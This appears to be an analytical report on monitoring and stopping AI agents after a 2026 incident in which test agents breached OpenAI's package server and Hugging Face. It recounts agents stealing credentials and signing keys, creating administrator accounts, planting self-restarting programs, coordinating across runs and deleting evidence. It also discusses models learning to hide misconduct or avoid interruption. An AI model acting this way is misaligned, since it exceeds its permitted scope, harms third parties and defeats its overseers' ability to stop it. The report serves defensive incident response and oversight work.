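A company that wants to learn of a breach while it can still interrupt the agents would need at least the following:

1. **Coverage.** Monitors read every run in which a model has tools, including training, research and safety tests. If a monitor fails, the runs that depend on it pause.
2. **Separate identities.** Each run has its own credentials, so staff can trace the use of a key to one run.
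3. **Independent signals.** The company monitors the agent's actions or reasoning, and also something that doesn't depend on the agent's account, such as network traffic.
4. **Checks before the action.** A blocking monitor examines the first contact with any outside system, the first use of a credential that the company didn't issue to that run, and any action that nobody can undo.
5. **Links between runs.** The system combines flags from runs that share a server, credential or destination, even if the company believes those runs are isolated.
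6. **Protected records.** Agents can't change or delete the logs that monitors read, and a gap in the logs raises an alert.
7. **A time limit.** The company estimates the shortest realistic time to each serious harm and sets a shorter limit for the alert. For stolen credentials, the limit has to be well under the 26 minutes that the July agents took to share them.
8. **Measured errors.** The company reports what share of runs it monitors, what share of harmful actions it misses and how many false alerts staff receive each day. It measures these on cases that it didn't use to build the monitor, including permitted work that looks suspicious.

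## From alert to stop: who decides, what is shut down and what keeps running

OpenAI's responders received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. They received another on 19 July and took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the agents. The company has since written a procedure for the time between an alert and a stop.

### Who decides, and how quickly

OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those about a breach of a critical security boundary, page responders at any hour, who can end the experiments themselves. If they can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page quickly.

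Under the procedure, responders now need a reason to let a run continue, whereas in June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Whether this would have changed the June decision depends on what counts as a false alert. The responders had correctly traced the port sweep to a hacking test, and a hurried responder could call that a false alarm. The rule would work better if responders had to establish not only where the signal came from but also that the agents were staying within their permitted scope. OpenAI's planned list of triggers should help, since it includes attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs, and the June agents were doing both.

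OpenAI's report does not specify what happens if the safety, security and research teams disagree. Suppose each team judges independently, correctly flags 60% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If any team can order a pause, the company pauses 94% of dangerous runs and 27% of harmless ones. If all three must agree, it pauses 22% of dangerous runs and 0.1% of harmless ones. Letting any team order a pause makes sense as long as staff can easily resume the run.

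Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have published a time limit of this kind. After its own incidents, Anthropic paused its cyber tests and added monitoring that can intervene in a run in real time. Such monitoring can block an action without waiting for a person, which makes a deadline less important, but somebody still has to decide what happens to the run and to others like it. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers models that might interfere with their operators' ability to shut them down, but it sets no limit in minutes.

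### Sixty minutes against the July timeline

Thirty minutes for the notification and 30 for the decision add up to an hour, not counting the time needed to carry out the stop. The table applies that hour to intervals from OpenAI's timeline, but the time of the host takeover in the last row comes from noze's summary of Hugging Face's report. The table assumes that a monitor flagged the first event in each row immediately.

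| First event | Later event | Interval | Time left to carry out the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June, 20:15: agents take over the package server | They create a second administrator account | 22 min | None (38 min late) |
| 11 July, 04:38: a Hugging Face server returns secrets | Agents share working credentials | 26 min | None (34 min late) |
| 11 July, 15:31: agents prepare a second attack | First command on a Hugging Face server | 36 min | None (24 min late) |
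| 11 July, 03:12: agents prepare the malicious dataset | A Hugging Face server returns secrets | 86 min | 26 min |
| 11 July, 16:07: first command on a server | Results from several machines | 111 min | 51 min |
| 11 July, 16:07: first command on a server | Full control of a host machine | 226 min | 166 min |

An hour for notification and decision is too long to stop the credentials from spreading, which took 26 minutes. Deciding faster wouldn't solve this, because notification alone may take 30 minutes. The results from several machines came 111 minutes after the first command, so an hour's delay would still leave 51 minutes to carry out the stop before then.

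These are favourable assumptions. OpenAI counts the first 30 minutes from when a monitor flags the activity, which may be long after the agent began. The 30 minutes is also a goal, and OpenAI hasn't published how often it meets that goal.

Agents had prepared the dataset by 03:12. An alert about that preparation would have led to a decision by 04:12, 23 minutes before they uploaded the dataset to Hugging Face. An alert raised only when the server returned its secrets seems too late to prevent the first leak.

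### What earlier stops gain and cost

Cutting the decision from 30 minutes to five would save 25 minutes, whereas acting when the agents reached the internet on 8 July, instead of waiting for the first leak, would have saved more than 76 hours. Stopping early also leaves less to repair. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), points out that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse with further actions based on it.

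Early signals are weaker, so acting on them means stopping more harmless runs. Let C be the cost of a needless pause, L the loss that a timely pause prevents, and p the probability that the alert is real. A pause is worth its cost if pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means that

p > C/(C + L).

If a needless pause costs €2,000 in idle computers and staff time, and a breach would cost €1 million, the company should pause whenever the chance of a real breach exceeds about one in 500. If the pause ruins a training job worth €200,000, the threshold rises to one in six. A company that can save a run and resume it later can therefore act on much weaker evidence. This calculation leaves out the effect on staff, who may look for excuses not to pause if they have to deal with harmless runs every night.

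Longer halts can also delay safety work, as happened at Anthropic. The company stopped its cyber tests on 23 July and soon resumed the internal ones. On 31 August, more than five weeks after the halt, it announced the end of its pause on external tests of unreleased models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Such tests are meant to find dangerous abilities before release. The halt was still justified, because the company had just learned that its models could get online during tests. A false alarm that staff resolve within an hour would be far less disruptive.

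### Six levels of stopping

A responder who decides to stop an agent still has to choose what to shut down. The choices range from refusing one action to locking away the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and can't run without.

| Level | What it ends | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse one action | That action | The agent, which can try another way |
| Pause a run | The agent's further actions | Programs it started elsewhere, its messages and all other runs |
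| Halt a class of runs | Every run of the chosen kind | Runs of other kinds, and planted programs |
| Revoke credentials | New access with those credentials, even by runs that nobody has found | Undiscovered credentials, and programs already running |
| Cut network access | Control from outside and further copying of data | Programs on the disconnected machines, and data already copied |
| Lock the weights | New runs on that model | Other models, and everything the agents left behind |

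Pausing one run does little if another agent can take over its work. The agent that started the main message board passed its research to a newer agent with the same task, which then organised much of what followed. Pausing the first agent after this handover would probably have changed little. METR estimates that the successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Nine of the 30 randomly chosen runs that the investigators examined had received work that originated with it.

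Programs that an agent plants can also keep running after the agent stops. The agents put a small program on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new commands every five seconds. It could have kept checking after the agent that created it stopped, and other agents with the right credentials could have sent it commands. According to noze, the agents' programs restarted themselves on eleven machines.

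OpenAI is developing a tool that can find and halt runs across the company by workload type, agent type or test. Responders would have to pick the right category. Halting every run on the research model would have left about 35 of the 700 agents in the July attack running, because roughly 5% did not use that model. It would also have missed the agents that became administrators on 19 July, which ran on another unreleased model. Halting every ExploitGym run would have stopped both groups, but not the agents that wrote a file to Hugging Face in May while working on a different task.

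A halt also has to cover runs that haven't started. More sets of agents began work on 10 and 11 July, and many of them joined the message board. Stopping only the agents active on 9 July would have left the later ones able to read the board and continue. On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the active runs and disabling ExploitGym at the same time, and by the next day it had fully blocked new runs.

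Revoking a credential works even if nobody knows which runs hold it, but some credentials can produce others. Many servers use a secret signing key to show that the access tokens they issue are genuine, so anyone who steals the key can make tokens that the server will accept. Agents stole such a key from OpenAI's package server on 13 July, and key material remained in a part of the server that other agents could read. The agents that found it six days later could make a new administrator token whenever they needed one. Deleting their accounts one by one wouldn't have kept them out while the server still accepted the key. Token lifetimes also matter, since agents had obtained tokens on 9 July that were valid for a year.

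Cutting network access can stop outside control before the defender has found every planted program. Hugging Face cut access on 13 July and also rebuilt the compromised machines. Rebuilding mattered because a program that restarts itself could resume its work once the connection returned. The cut must also cover indirect routes, such as the package server used in July. OpenAI at first denied all outbound traffic from its research containers, and later removed the server from that environment.

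Locking a model's weights can stop runs that nobody knew about, but only if the company knows where every copy is. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all workloads using the research model's family had stopped, and the company had locked the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, a checkpoint saved during training that received little traffic. For up to six days, one version was still available after staff had reported a complete shutdown. To avoid this, a company needs a list of every stored version and the machines that can run it before anything goes wrong.

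### The clean-up after 19 July

OpenAI's responders spent the first hours of 20 July removing what the agents had built. They ended six groups of containers, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. One account, which an agent had created at 16:48 on 19 July, remained until 00:55, more than seven hours after the responders began stopping the runs. Until then, any agent they had missed could have used the account if it had the password.

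The agents had also set up public load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it to internal machines. OpenAI says these potentially exposed a limited part of its internal infrastructure. The opening didn't depend on a running agent, so it would have remained after every run ended, and human attackers could have found it.

OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew were compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. When intruders have had full control of a system, rebuilding it is safer than undoing their changes one at a time, because nobody can be sure of having found them all.

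A hasty clean-up can destroy evidence. The agents had kept stolen data and tools in a customer's account at another company's storage service. OpenAI preserved these files while removing them from public view, and its responders found Hugging Face credentials among them. OpenAI therefore contacted Hugging Face, and learned whose agents had attacked that company. If the responders had deleted everything, the connection might have taken longer to find.

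Other copies stayed online, and in September, over two months after the attack, outside researchers writing on Swarm traces found more than 80,000 pieces of attack code on public web pages. Some of it contained Hugging Face's access keys. Hugging Face had revoked those keys in July, so they no longer worked, but it hadn't known about this set of pages. A company is unlikely to find every copy of a stolen secret, so revoking it matters more than deleting the copies.

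### Stopping halfway through a change

Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database. It copies each batch, checks the copy and then deletes the originals. Stopping it after the copying leaves duplicates, while stopping it during the deletion leaves some records in both databases and others only in the new one. A program that relies on either database may then give wrong answers. The agent may also leave the old database locked.

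Databases solve the simplest version of this problem with transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect completely or not at all. An interrupted transaction leaves the data unchanged. But an agent's work often involves several systems that don't share a transaction. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a method for long jobs in *Sagas* (1987). The programmer divides the job into steps and writes a compensating step for each one. If the job fails after its third step, the system runs the compensating steps for the third, second and first, in that order.

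Not every action has a real compensation. A company can refund a mistaken payment, but it can't make people forget a customer's medical records.

For an AI agent, a safe state is one in which nothing the agent started is still running, no change is half finished, and leaving the system alone does no further harm. Rollback, or returning to an earlier state, requires a record of each change and a copy of the earlier data, both stored where the agent can't alter them. Staff also need to have practised restoring that copy. The stop can have two stages. The system first blocks every new action, and then an ordinary program, written in advance, finishes or reverses the change under way.

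The stopped agent shouldn't do the repair, because it would have to keep its access. Some of the July agents also tried to delete evidence of what they had done, according to Swarm traces. Giving the repair to a different agent isn't necessarily safe either. Venkata's paper describes how incident-response systems built on language models can increase risk by attempting one repair after another.

A breach should still be stopped, even partway through, because losing half of a file is usually less harmful than losing all of it. Shutting down the container for a hacking test doesn't interrupt anything customers depend on. A safe state matters most for an agent that runs a live service, and the service's owner should work out what that state is before giving the agent access.

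### Safe interruption as a formal problem

Researchers have also studied whether interrupting an agent changes what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the standard form of this question. The paper covers reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards.

In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or carry in boxes from outside. The outdoor job is more important and earns a larger reward, but when it rains, a person has to switch the robot off and carry it inside. Suppose the reward is 1 for the outdoor job and 0.6 for the indoor job, and rain interrupts half of the outdoor jobs, which then earn nothing. The outdoor job earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted it to work outside. A more capable agent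 might learn to keep people away from the off switch.

An agent is safely interruptible, roughly, if interruptions don't prevent it from learning the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that a common method called Q-learning already has this property. The method keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s. After each action, it moves the estimate towards

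r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and the maximum is taken over every action a′ the agent could take next. An interruption changes what the agent does next but not which action would have been best, so it leaves no lasting bias. A related method, Sarsa, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, so if a person forces a poor action, its low value makes the previous choice look worse than it was. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change to Sarsa removes this bias.

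In the model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an agent that is unsure what its owner wants has a reason not to disable its off switch, because a sensible owner will press it only when the agent is about to do something unwanted. The incentive disappears if the agent is certain it knows better. El Mahdi El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) extended Orseau and Armstrong's definition to several agents that learn at the same time, where interrupting one agent can distort what the others learn from its behaviour. They found that agents learning independently can avoid this if they can detect interruptions and exclude the affected experience from their learning.

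These proofs don't carry over directly to AI agents. Developers usually train language models on what the model did, which is closer to Sarsa than to Q-learning. If a developer gives interrupted training runs no reward, the model learns to avoid interruptions, either by behaving well or by hiding what it does. If the developer discards those runs, the model doesn't learn from them to avoid interruptions, but training still rewards runs in which nobody noticed the misconduct.

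Current models usually comply with instructions to stop, but not reliably enough for a company to depend on it. The six levels of stopping don't require the agents' cooperation, as long as the agents can't access the controls.

### When the victim can't reach the source

In July, Hugging Face could refuse the agents' requests, revoke its credentials and cut its network connections. Only OpenAI could pause the runs, halt the test or lock the weights, but it didn't know its agents were involved.

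The two companies were slow to make the connection. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement when it disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only to ask about OpenAI's own data. On 20 July, after its own alert, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again, this time about the credentials it had found. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs this exchange from OpenAI's talk at Black Hat, a security conference.

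Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. It also reported that it had found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. Each company's evidence was much clearer alongside the other's. The date Hugging Face found the server's name isn't public. If it already had the name on 17 July, comparing evidence that day could have led OpenAI to its agents two days before the alert, and before they read 956 of its secrets.

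Companies can compare such evidence without revealing secrets to each other. Each one runs its stolen credentials through a hash function, which turns them into codes that nobody can feasibly reverse, and shares only the codes. If two codes match, both companies have found the same credential. The method is safe for long random tokens but not for short passwords, because an outsider could hash millions of likely passwords and look for a match.

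Many organisations publish an address for security reports, often in a standard file called security.txt, but reports sent there may go unread over a weekend. For a live breach, an AI company would need a line answered at any hour by a person who can halt runs or quickly reach somebody who can. OpenAI's new protocol will clarify who coordinates notifying affected organisations, but those organisations also need a way to reach OpenAI.

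Impostors could use an emergency line to disrupt a competitor's work, so the person who answers should check the caller's evidence before acting. A time, a network address and a few hashed credentials would be enough to search the company's records. If the records matched, the 30-minute rule could apply as it does to an internal alert. A victim that doesn't know whose agents are attacking could send the same evidence to every large AI company. Most would find nothing, but an automatic search would take little effort.

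If an agent's traffic were traceable, a victim would know whom to call. A company can send its agents' requests from a published list of network addresses, or add a cryptographic signature to each request, as OpenAI has done for its ChatGPT agent. An escaped agent has no reason to identify itself, so the company's network equipment has to add the identifying label as traffic leaves its network. Even this would have had limited value in July, because the agents reached Hugging Face through other services, including the customer's application on Modal, and a label on the first connection doesn't automatically pass to the next one.

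Responders would then have to trace the attack back one company at a time. Hugging Face could ask Modal who had connected to the application, Modal's customer might find an address belonging to OpenAI or to another service in between, and OpenAI could look for the run responsible. If three organisations took an hour each, the trace would take three hours, a small part of the attack's 57 hours and 36 minutes. Every operator would need to keep a record linking each outbound connection to a run. That would have been difficult for OpenAI in July, because traffic from many runs left through the same package server. Such records can also reveal what customers' agents are doing, so a company should answer only questions about a particular address and time.

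Some organisations won't learn that they were involved unless the operator tells them. The founders of the startup Parse learned on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had tried to use its product in June, according to their account on Swarm traces. An operator that records outbound connections could list every organisation its agents contacted and start notifying them as soon as the runs stop.
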